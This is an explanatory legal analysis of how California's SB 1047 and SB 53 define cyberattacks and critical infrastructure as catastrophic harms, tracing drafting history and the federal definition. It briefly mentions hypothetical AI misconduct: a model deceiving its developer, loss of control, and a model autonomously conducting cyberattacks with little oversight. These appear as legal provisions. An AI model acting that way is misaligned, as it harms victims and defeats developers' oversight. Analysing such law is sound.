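# Critical infrastructure attacks in California's SB 1047 and SB 53

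## What are SB 1047 and SB 53, and why do their definitions of harm matter?

Senate Bill 1047 and Senate Bill 53 are California bills on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. The Legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of SB 53. That is a fair description of the duties in the two bills, but their definitions of harm are less simple to compare.

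Both bills list the kinds of disaster they cover, which SB 1047 called "critical harm" and SB 53 calls "catastrophic risk". Both lists include cyberattacks, but SB 1047 counted only attacks on critical infrastructure, while SB 53 leaves infrastructure out of its definition and counts attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. How much this difference matters depends on what developers have to do about the listed disasters.

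### Frontier models and cyberattacks

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable AI systems of its day. Companies train these models on a large and varied body of text, code and often images, so one general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software or answer a question about chemistry. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" whose training takes more than a set amount of computing. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can do a wide range of tasks.

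Both bills put that amount at 10^26 operations, an operation being a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. SB 1047's separate rules for "computing clusters" give a sense of scale. They covered linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that minimum capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they do not reach the theoretical maximum.

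In ordinary usage, a cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to break into, disrupt, damage or steal from computers and networks. People use the word for stealing a shop's customer records, locking a hospital's files until it pays a ransom, and tampering with a power station's controls. It applies whatever the target or the amount of damage, and whether a person or a program issued the commands. Neither bill defines the word, so any limit on its meaning has to come from the surrounding text.

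### From the veto to the signature

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors (in California, outside groups that back a bill) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. In June, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defended the bill. It called the requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train and because the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

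*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, staunchly resisted SB 1047. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 a day later (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Legislators had by then amended the text ten times.

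In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system is used in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it would hold large models to stringent standards even for basic functions. He wanted any framework to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, and thought this one did not.

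In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he conceded that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He did not object to the list of critical harms. He mentioned critical infrastructure twice, both times when giving examples of work the state was already doing by other means.

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener had introduced SB 53 on 7 January, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, before the report came out. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described an amended bill that sought to carry out the working group's recommendations and took a "light-touch approach" built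 on transparency. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the final text by 29 to 8 the next day. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that business groups still opposed the bill, even though it had been tailored to suit the industry. In the California Governor's Office's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Newsom praised the balance between protecting communities and letting the industry grow. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and the former state Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also welcomed there a move towards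 the "trust but verify" principles of their report.

### Which developers the bills cover

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" had to be trained using more than 10^26 operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) somebody else's covered model could also come under the bill if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

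SB 53 keeps SB 1047's computing threshold but drops its minimum training cost. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the enacted text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The text defines a frontier model as any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Without a minimum cost, SB 53 can cover models that SB 1047 would have excluded if computing gets cheaper, such as one that passes the threshold for $60 million.

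Under SB 53, anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" with a few basic duties. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

SB 53 still selects models by size, which is odd given Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He had said the key question in the debate was whether to regulate models by size, yet the law he signed uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Legislature addressed his point only in the bill's findings, where it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and warrant further legislation.

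### How a definition of harm works as a trigger

The duties in both bills refer to the defined harm by name rather than describing it again. Changing the definition therefore changes every duty that uses the term, even if the duty's wording stays the same.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm determined what a developer had to guard against. Before training began, the developer needed a written safety and security protocol, protection against intruders and the ability to shut the model down. It had to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of such a harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill forbade release.

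SB 53 has no such ban. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The developer chooses its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities become worrying, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers the framework must address.

Suppose a company's tests find that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. Chemical weapons are on both bills' lists of harms. SB 1047 would have required the company to build safeguards and barred it from releasing the model while an unreasonable risk of mass casualties remained. Under SB 53 the company, if it is large, may release the model as long as it measures the model against its own thresholds, applies the mitigations its framework promises and publishes a summary of the assessment with the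 release. If the tests instead found that the model screens out job applicants by race, neither bill would require anything of the company, because that harm is on neither list, though civil rights law might.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed), for critical harms | SB 53 (in force), for catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk | Large developers: follow the published framework |
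| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; large developers publish risk summaries |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | Large developers: describe how they use third parties |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| Protected disclosures by staff | Unreasonable risk of a critical harm, or a breach of the developer's duties | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |

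The bills differ in which events developers must report, as well as in their deadlines. SB 1047 required a report when an event "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), even if nobody had been hurt. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident, only two of which depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. One is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The other is a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The remaining two, unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, must be reported if they cause death or bodily injury, even to one person. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate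 authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. This duty applies before any incident or public release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a Washington policy group, describes the law as focused on the deployment stage. That description reasonably fits the public reports but leaves out these confidential summaries, whose subject also depends on the definition of catastrophic risk.

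The definition of harm partly determines what employees can disclose without retaliation. SB 1047 would have protected staff and contractors who warned the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner of an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A worker whose concern falls outside the definition has to show reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken another part of the act, or rely on California's general whistleblower law.

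SB 53 also lowered the maximum penalty, to $1 million per violation. For a violation that caused injury or property damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million minimum, that comes to $10 million and $30 million.

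Neither bill gave an agency the power to rewrite the list of harms. SB 1047 would have let the Government Operations Agency revise the computing thresholds starting in 2027, and its dollar figures for damage would have risen with inflation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and sends recommendations to the Legislature, but this mandate doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

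## Which cyberattacks counted as a critical harm under SB 1047?

Cyberattacks were one of four categories of critical harm in SB 1047's enrolled text, the version that both houses of the California Legislature approved and sent to the governor. The other three covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight; and, as a catch-all, other grave harms of comparable severity.

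The cyberattack category required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The harm also had to result from "a model conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," one or more such attacks. The bill's opening findings, which explained its purpose and imposed no duties, were broader. From February to August, they included a warning about "weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities" without mentioning infrastructure.

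### How much harm an attack had to do

Neither the enrolled text of SB 1047 nor its February, April and June drafts defined "mass casualties" or gave a minimum number of victims, although the weapons category used the phrase from the start. In ordinary usage casualties include the injured as well as the dead, but a court would have had to decide whether the injured counted and how many victims were enough. If an attack had disabled a hospital network and twelve patients had died because they could not get treatment, the Attorney General could have called that mass casualties and the developer could have denied it. SB 53 later used a number instead.

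An attack that hurt nobody could still qualify if it caused $500 million in damage. The bill did not define "damage" either, which is a problem because many cyberattacks destroy very little. A fuel pipeline that shuts for a week after an attack may be physically intact while its owner and customers lose large sums. The wording favors counting those losses, because the $500 million figure applies to "damage" without limiting it to property, whereas the category on crimes by models specifies "property damage, or property loss."

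The damage from several attacks could be added together. If a gang followed a model's instructions to attack 20 water utilities and did $30 million of damage at each, the $600 million total would pass the threshold. Attacks by separate gangs that used the same model but didn't know of each other probably would not have counted as a "series". Earlier drafts required the incidents to be "related", and "series" also suggests some connection.

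### The target and the model's part in the attack

The cyberattack had to target critical infrastructure, which the bill defined by the debilitating effect its loss would have in the state. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave power plants as its example.

The cyberattack category refers to critical infrastructure twice, once for the attacks that do the damage and once for the attacks that the model conducts or explains. This could have mattered when an attack spread. Suppose a model gave criminals precise instructions for breaking into an office software company, and their malicious code then reached power companies through a routine update. The damage would have come from an attack that hit infrastructure, but the instructions were for attacking a software company. The model's developer could have argued that the model never explained how to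 attack critical infrastructure.

"Conducting" covered a model that carried out the attack itself, whether or not a person was directing it. "Precise instructions" covered attacks that people carried out using instructions from a model. The bill set no standard for how precise the instructions had to be. A plan that named the flaw in a utility's software and listed the commands to run would surely have counted, while a general explanation of how power grids use remote controls would not have.

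It is less clear whether attack code counted as instructions. A program is a set of instructions for a computer, and the bill probably meant instructions for people. Still, it would be strange to count written instructions for an attack but not a finished program that carries it out. Other kinds of help seem too remote to count. For example, a model that only wrote a phishing email to get an employee's password would have helped with one step of the attack without giving instructions for conducting it.

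### Material enablement and the three exclusions

Harm in any of the four categories counted only if a covered model or a derivative of one (such as a copy or a lightly fine-tuned version) had "caused or materially enabled" it. The bill did not define this phrase, but it listed three exclusions that narrowed it.

The first exclusion covered harm from information that a model outputs, if an ordinary person could reasonably get the same information publicly from a source other than a covered model. The June version had excluded any information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". Writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the exclusion was not meant to cover information that only people with highly specialized skills could find or use. His example was an expert synthesis of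 obscure virology papers to make a bioweapon. The same reasoning applies to a model that pieces together an attack on a water system from scattered technical reports about the system's equipment, even if every report is public.

The exclusion for publicly available information could not have helped a developer whose model conducted the attack itself, because the harm would have come from the model's actions rather than from information it gave someone. The exclusion did limit which human-directed attacks counted. Security researchers publish a great deal about software flaws, so a developer could have argued that an ordinary person could have found much of the model's advice with a search engine.

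The second exclusion applied when a model was combined with other software but did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause the harm. For instance, a gang might build a covered model into its attack program only to translate ransom notes. The program would do the same damage without the model, so the model's developer would not be responsible under the bill.

The third exclusion applied to harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. The original developer would not be liable under ordinary tort law, which governs civil liability for injuries, and Calvin wrote that the amendment made clear the bill did not override that standard.

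*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide that defends the bill, explains this exclusion with a "but-for" test, under which a harm is excluded if the malicious actor would have caused it anyway. Applied strictly, the test gives an odd result when two companies' models could each have supplied the same attack plan, since each developer could argue that the attacker would have used the other's model. The exclusion for public information avoids that problem by disregarding what other covered models could provide. The exclusion for the developer's conduct has no such wording, although a court could have read "materially enabled" more loosely than the guide does.

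### How the wording changed during 2024

The category looked different when Wiener introduced the bill, but the infrastructure qualifier was already there. The main versions compare as follows.

| Text | Harm required in the cyberattack category | Connection to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February, as introduced | $500 million in damage, from one incident or several related ones | People could use the model to enable the harm, which would be significantly more difficult without it |
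| 5 June | As in February | Nearly as in February |
| 18 June, committee amendments | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, from one incident or several related ones | The model causes or enables the harm |
| Enrolled text, late August | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage, from one attack or a series | The model causes or materially enables the harm, by conducting the attack or giving precise instructions |

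The introduced bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), based its duties on "hazardous capability", meaning a model's capacity to be used to enable one of the listed harms "in a way that would be significantly more difficult" without a covered model. Casualties counted in the weapons category but not in the cyberattack category. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed hundreds of people and did $100 million in damage could therefore have qualified only under the catch-all category.

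Legislators then amended the bill six times without changing the cyberattack wording. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis of the 20 March version, summarizes the category as $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The California Legislature's versions of 16 April and 5 June still have the February wording. By 5 June, the comparison in the lead-in had changed slightly and was based on how hard the harm would be to cause without a covered model that did not qualify for a "limited duty exemption". This exemption lifted most of the bill's duties for a model if its developer could give reasonable assurance that the model lacked hazardous capabilities.

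The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the main changes as amendments for its hearing on 18 June. Its staff objected that the bill switched between "hazardous capability" and "critical harm", and defined the second only by reference to the first. The amendments dropped "hazardous capability" and rewrote the bill's duties in terms of the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm.

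They also removed the "significantly more difficult" test. The staff thought it exempted too much. Their example was a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. Wiener and the sponsors said the test was only meant to exempt information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee replaced it with the exclusion for public information.

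Under the old test, a cyberattack counted only if it would have been significantly more difficult without the model. This favored developers when the attackers were already skilled. If a foreign intelligence service could have shut down a power grid about as easily without the model, its attack would not have counted, even if it used the model. The June wording required only that the model caused or enabled the harm, and it excluded cases where the model's contribution was public information.

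The staff called the new exclusion "imperfect". They worried that it would in effect give advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. They also worried that it did not address information that another AI system had put online. The enrolled text partly addressed the second concern by requiring a source other than a covered model.

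The June amendments added mass casualties to both the cyberattack category and the category on crimes by models. The analysis shows the addition in its marked-up text but does not explain it. The most likely reason is consistency, because the weapons category had included casualties since February and there is no obvious reason to treat deaths from a failed water system differently.

The Assembly later added the requirement that a model conduct the attack or give precise instructions, in one of four rounds of amendments that FastDemocracy dates to 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which describes the bill after its mid-August changes, already has the words "precise instructions" but does not mention a model conducting an attack. This is only weak evidence that legislators added "conducting" on 22 August, because the summary also omits mass casualties,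 which had been in the committee's text since June.

Calvin's overview does not mention or explain any change to the cyberattack wording. The change narrowed the category. In February, an attack could count if a model enabled it in any way, including by writing one component of the attackers' software. By the end of August, the model's role had to be much more direct.

### Crimes by a model with limited human oversight

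Some attacks outside the cyberattack category would have fallen under the category on crimes by models, which had the same thresholds of mass casualties or $500 million in damage but did not limit the target. The California Legislature's enrolled text set two conditions for this category. First, the model had to act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Second, its conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, and had to be a crime under the Penal Code if a human committed it. The crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and soliciting or helping with such a crime also counted.

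The category for a model's autonomous conduct changed more often than the cyberattack category. In February it covered a model that "autonomously engages" in any conduct that would violate the Penal Code. By 5 June it covered conduct that would be a crime if committed by a human with "the necessary mental state", and the conduct had to cause bodily harm, theft or harm to property. The June committee amendments limited it to serious or violent felonies. California's lists of those felonies consist mostly of crimes such as murder, robbery and arson, so a purely financial cyberattack might no longer have counted. The enrolled text removed that limit.

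The obvious crime to test is computer intrusion under section 502 of the Penal Code, California's main computer crime statute, which punishes people who knowingly and without permission break into, damage or disrupt computers. Knowledge is not on the category's list of mental states, so a developer could have argued that some of these offenses did not qualify. I doubt this argument would have mattered much in practice, because an attack that does $500 million in damage will usually involve deliberate destruction, theft or extortion, and theft and extortion themselves require intent.

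The property condition is harder to meet. An attack that floods a company's website with traffic, so that customers cannot reach it, may cost the company a lot in sales without damaging or taking any property. If a model ran such an attack on its own against an online retailer, the lost sales could reach $500 million and the category might still not apply.

The critical infrastructure requirement made little difference for most other attacks by models acting on their own. Suppose a model with almost no supervision locked a clothing chain's computers, destroyed its records and caused $700 million in damage. The chain is not critical infrastructure on any natural reading, but the category for crimes by models would have covered the attack. If the model had attacked a power company instead, both categories would have applied.

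### Human-directed attacks and the catch-all

Suppose that people attacked the clothing chain using precise instructions from a model and did the same $700 million in damage. The cyberattack category would not have applied, because the chain is not critical infrastructure. The category on crimes by models would probably not have applied either, because people ran the attack. The same goes for a model that broke into the chain's computers under close human direction, because the category on crimes covered only models that acted with limited human supervision.

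The category on crimes by models included aiding and abetting, but the bill did not say whose oversight had to be limited. A chatbot usually answers its users without anyone at the developer watching. If "oversight" meant the developer's oversight, the category might have covered a model that knowingly helped a criminal, as a human accomplice would, even though the criminal was in charge. The infrastructure qualifier would then have been nearly redundant for attackers who told the model what they were doing. It seems more natural to treat the user as a human supervising the model, at least when the user decides each step, but the text allows the other reading.

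The remaining possibility is the catch-all, which began as "other threats to public safety and security" of comparable severity. The text of 5 June says "grave threats", and the committee's amendments of 18 June changed this to "grave harms". A $700 million loss is comparable in severity to the other categories if measured in money, but a clothing chain's loss, however large, is hardly a harm to public safety and security. Also, if the catch-all covered every cyberattack that cost $500 million, the words "on critical infrastructure" would have been redundant, and courts generally avoid reading a statute that way.

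The catch-all fits better when an attack kills people without disabling infrastructure. If attackers used a model's instructions to tamper with thousands of insulin pumps, the deaths would be a grave harm to public safety, so it would not matter much whether the pumps were critical infrastructure. The critical infrastructure requirement therefore mattered most for human-directed attacks that caused very expensive damage but no deaths, because neither of the other categories reliably covered them.

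### Shutdowns and the infrastructure that depends on models

The bill also used the term "critical infrastructure" in its rules on shutting models down. A developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled. When shutting models down, the developer had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

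Here the danger came from losing a model that infrastructure depended on. If a grid operator used a covered model to balance supply and demand, switching it off without warning might cause the kind of blackout the bill was meant to prevent. The clause only required the developer to consider this risk, and the words "as appropriate" left some discretion even about that. It did not forbid the shutdown or require the developer to warn the operator.

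The June committee text required the ability to shut down but did not mention infrastructure. Legislators added the clause in one of the Assembly's later rounds of amendments. Calvin's overview of the August amendments does not mention the clause, but it does mention a third use of the term "critical infrastructure", in the expansion of the Board of Frontier Models from five members to nine. The board was to approve the state's regulations under the bill, and the enrolled text reserved one seat for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

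## Where did SB 1047's definition of critical infrastructure come from?

SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure as "assets, systems, and networks, whether physical or virtual," whose loss would have a "debilitating effect." It listed the interests that the effect had to concern as "physical security, economic security, public health, or safety in the state." This wording is from the enrolled text, which appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The California Legislature's version of 7 February has an identical definition in the same subdivision.

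SB 1047 spells out its definition of critical infrastructure in full and cites no other law. Drafters often borrow a definition by citing the statute that contains it, as Congress has often done with this term. The committee analyses are little help in tracing the definition's origin. In April 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out several official definitions of artificial intelligence, but it left critical infrastructure out of its list of the bill's own definitions. The conclusion that SB 1047 borrowed federal wording is therefore an inference, though a strong one, from phrases the bill shares with federal law.

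### The federal definition and its variants

The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the idea of critical infrastructure to the years between the world wars, when American and British theorists hoped to defeat an enemy with little effort by bombing its industry. During the Second World War, Allied planners struggled to identify targets whose loss would cripple the Axis economies, which often absorbed the damage.

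In 1998 President Clinton issued a directive that limited critical infrastructure to systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government." About six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress wrote the current definition as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. That definition, now in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* at 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact." The impact can be on security, on the economic security of the nation, on public health or safety at the national level, or on "any combination" of these.

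Obama (2013) repeated that definition in Presidential Policy Directive 21 and named 16 sectors of the economy and government that contain critical infrastructure. Biden (2024) replaced the directive with *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22), which kept the 16 sectors and nearly the same definition. Biden signed NSM-22 on 30 April 2024, almost three months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, so it cannot have been the bill's model.

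The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates federal work on infrastructure, introduces the sectors with a slightly different sentence. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* has "assets, systems, and networks" where the statute has "systems and assets," "incapacitation" where it has "incapacity," and "debilitating effect" where it has "debilitating impact." These differences hardly affect the meaning, but they help trace the bill's wording because SB 1047 uses CISA's version of all three. CISA's sentence is also older than the bill. It appears in a copy of *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* archived in December 2020, and the Department of Homeland Security used the same phrases in *What Is Critical Infrastructure?*, archived in 2016.

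California's own *Government Code section 8592.30* defines "critical infrastructure controls" as the networks and systems that control vital assets. For example, the computers that open a dam's gates are controls, and the dam is the asset. Cal OES's web page *Critical Infrastructure Protection* also gives a general definition of critical infrastructure, which adapts CISA's sentence to the state.

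| Text | What it covers | Must it be "so vital"? | Effect of losing it | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Assets, systems, and networks | No | Debilitating effect | Physical security, economic security, public health, safety |
| 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), PPD-21 | Systems and assets | Yes, to the United States | Debilitating impact | Security, national economic security, national public health or safety |
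| CISA | Assets, systems, and networks | Yes, to the United States | Debilitating effect | As in 5195c(e) |
| Government Code 8592.30 | Networks and systems controlling assets | Yes, to the state | Debilitating impact | Public health, safety, economic security |
| Cal OES | Assets, systems, and networks | Yes, to California | Debilitating effect | Security, economic security, public health or safety |

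The OES sentence is the closest match, since it combines CISA's vocabulary with a state's point of view. But the page is undated, so OES may have written it after the bill. Among the texts that certainly predate the bill, CISA's sentence is the closest. Removing its references to the nation produces most of SB 1047's definition. A drafter could have made those changes directly or copied an intermediate text, such as another state's bill, that already had them.

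The word "physical" in SB 1047's phrase "physical security" does not come from CISA's sentence or from federal law, which refers to "security." The Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Security*, a page archived in December 2020, refers to "our physical or economic security," so this word may also have a federal source.

### What the changes do

The most noticeable omission from SB 1047's definition is "so vital," a phrase found in all the federal and Californian models in the table. A developer's lawyer could have complained that the bill therefore covered infrastructure that was merely useful. The Attorney General could have argued that the Legislature knew the usual phrase, having used it in the Government Code, and left it out to lower the threshold.

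The omission probably matters less than either argument implies. Under the federal definition, an asset is "so vital" if losing it would be debilitating. SB 1047 kept the requirement of a debilitating effect, so any asset that meets it is vital in the ordinary sense. The bill's real change was to drop the link to the whole country, which was necessary in a state law.

The Congressional Research Service describes two other federal definitions that also lack "so vital." The federal sentencing guidelines, which allow longer sentences for some computer crimes that disrupt critical infrastructure, define it as systems and assets "vital" to defense, security, the economy, or public health or safety. A law on electric grid emergencies covers parts of the system whose loss would "negatively affect" similar interests. That is a much lower standard than SB 1047's, which requires a debilitating effect.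 For example, a minor rise in electricity prices would negatively affect economic security but would not be debilitating.

The phrase "physical security" narrows the bill slightly. If hackers wiped a county's voter registration records a week before an election, the loss could harm "security" in the broad federal sense, which includes the security of government. It would be harder to describe the loss as a threat to physical security, the economy, public health or safety. Similarly, if foreign spies disabled a network at a defense contractor in California, national security might suffer while everyone in the state remained physically safe.

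SB 1047 also omitted the federal definition's reference to "any combination" of the listed interests. If losing an asset did moderate harm to both the economy and public health, the federal wording would make it easier for a court to consider the two harms together. A court could still have done so under SB 1047, but a developer could have argued that at least one of the effects must be debilitating by itself.

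### What "in the state" covers

The definition ends with the words "in the state," which could apply to all four interests in the list or only to the last, "safety." On the broad reading, the debilitating effect must occur in California. On the narrow reading, the other three interests have no geographical limit.

Courts have a rule of thumb for each reading: a closing phrase applies only to the last item before it, or it applies to every item when the items form a simple parallel series. The broad reading makes more sense here, because it is hard to see why California would consider safety only within its borders but public health anywhere in the world.

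Even on the broad reading, the effect of losing an asset had to be in California, but the asset could be elsewhere. In his directive, Obama similarly told agencies to work with other countries on infrastructure abroad "on which the Nation depends." California depends on its neighbors for some of its power and fuel, so a definition limited to assets inside the state would have left out some obvious targets.

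SB 1047's definition is also ambiguous about scale. A debilitating effect on public health "in the state" could mean an effect on the health of California as a whole or a severe effect on people in one town, and the difference matters most for small utilities. Federal law avoids this question for health and the economy because it requires the effect to be national.

### No sectors and no official list

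The 16 federal sectors are chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defense industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation systems; and water and wastewater. At least one federal agency is responsible for each. The Secretary of Homeland Security periodically reviews the list, but Biden added nothing to it in 2024. Two years earlier, a department report had raised the possibility of adding sectors for space and the bioeconomy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024).

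SB 1047 listed no sectors. A court could have looked to the federal list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors for guidance, but being in a sector would not have settled whether a target was critical. Otherwise, every shopping center would be critical infrastructure, because shopping centers are in the commercial facilities sector. Federal rulemakers also distinguish between being in a sector and being critical infrastructure. In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule requiring companies in the 16 sectors to report cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service explains that the proposal would cover some companies because of their size, even if none of their systems met the statutory definition of critical infrastructure.

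SB 1047 did not direct any agency to designate critical assets. For the state's own computers, another section of the California Government Code requires each state agency to give the Department of Technology an inventory of the critical infrastructure controls in its possession. That inventory would have been of little use to an AI company because most infrastructure belongs to private firms or local governments.

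Under SB 1047, the developer would have made the first judgment when it assessed its model. If the Attorney General had disagreed, a court would have decided. Judges already make this kind of decision under the federal sentencing guidelines, but only after a crime, when they know what the attacker hit. An AI developer would have had to consider possible targets before any attack.

Developers could often have tested their models without a list of critical infrastructure. For example, a developer testing whether its model can take over power plants' control systems does not need to know which plants qualify, since the same skill works against large and small ones. The lack of a list would have mattered more after an attack, when the Attorney General would have had to show that a particular victim was critical infrastructure.

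### Six targets under the definition

A regional power grid clearly qualifies as critical infrastructure. Without power, water pumps and traffic signals stop, and hospitals have to rely on generators. According to FEMA's *Critical Infrastructure Sector Descriptions*, the American economy cannot function without a stable supply of energy. The California Legislature recognizes the critical nature of the state's energy and communication infrastructure in *Government Code section 15470*. A single substation is less certain to qualify, because the grid may be able to route power around it.

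It is arguable whether a small water utility counts as critical infrastructure. Suppose an attack leaves the 4,000 people it serves in one valley without safe water for a month. Public health in the valley suffers badly, but statewide health figures barely change. The utility qualifies if a local effect is enough, but probably not if the effect has to reach the state as a whole, even though it belongs to one of the 16 federal sectors.

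The answer changes if attackers hit 50 small utilities at once. SB 1047 covered "systems" and "networks" as well as single assets, so the Attorney General could have treated the utilities together as the state's rural water system, even if their computers weren't connected. CISA officials described the same problem in federal programs, telling government auditors that the effect of losing any one asset may fall below the federal thresholds while the total effect of losing many is nationally significant.

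A hospital payment network passes claims and money between insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. It is mostly software and data, but the definition includes virtual systems. If most of California's hospitals use one network and have no substitute, a long outage could leave them unable to pay staff or buy medicine. There would then be a strong case, on both economic and health grounds, that the network is critical infrastructure. Its status is arguable if hospitals can move to a competitor within a few days, or if the network handles only a small share of their claims.

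Cloud providers rent out computing and storage over the internet. SB 1047's definition applied to assets, systems and networks rather than to companies, so whether an attack on a provider counted as an attack on critical infrastructure would have depended largely on which part of the business it disabled. Cal OES's *Critical Infrastructure Vital in Keeping Californians Safe* lists "the internet" and hospitals as examples of critical infrastructure. A group of data centers that runs hospital records and emergency dispatch across the state should therefore qualify, but the same company's photo storage service should not.

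A car maker is the weakest of the six candidates. Critical manufacturing is a federal sector, which supports including it, and a closed factory can hurt suppliers and workers across a region. But drivers can keep their old cars or buy from another company, and a temporary loss of production would rarely debilitate the economic security of a state as large as California, even if the company lost an enormous amount of revenue. An attack on the network that sends software to cars already on the road would be different, because disabling thousands of cars in traffic would directly threaten safety.

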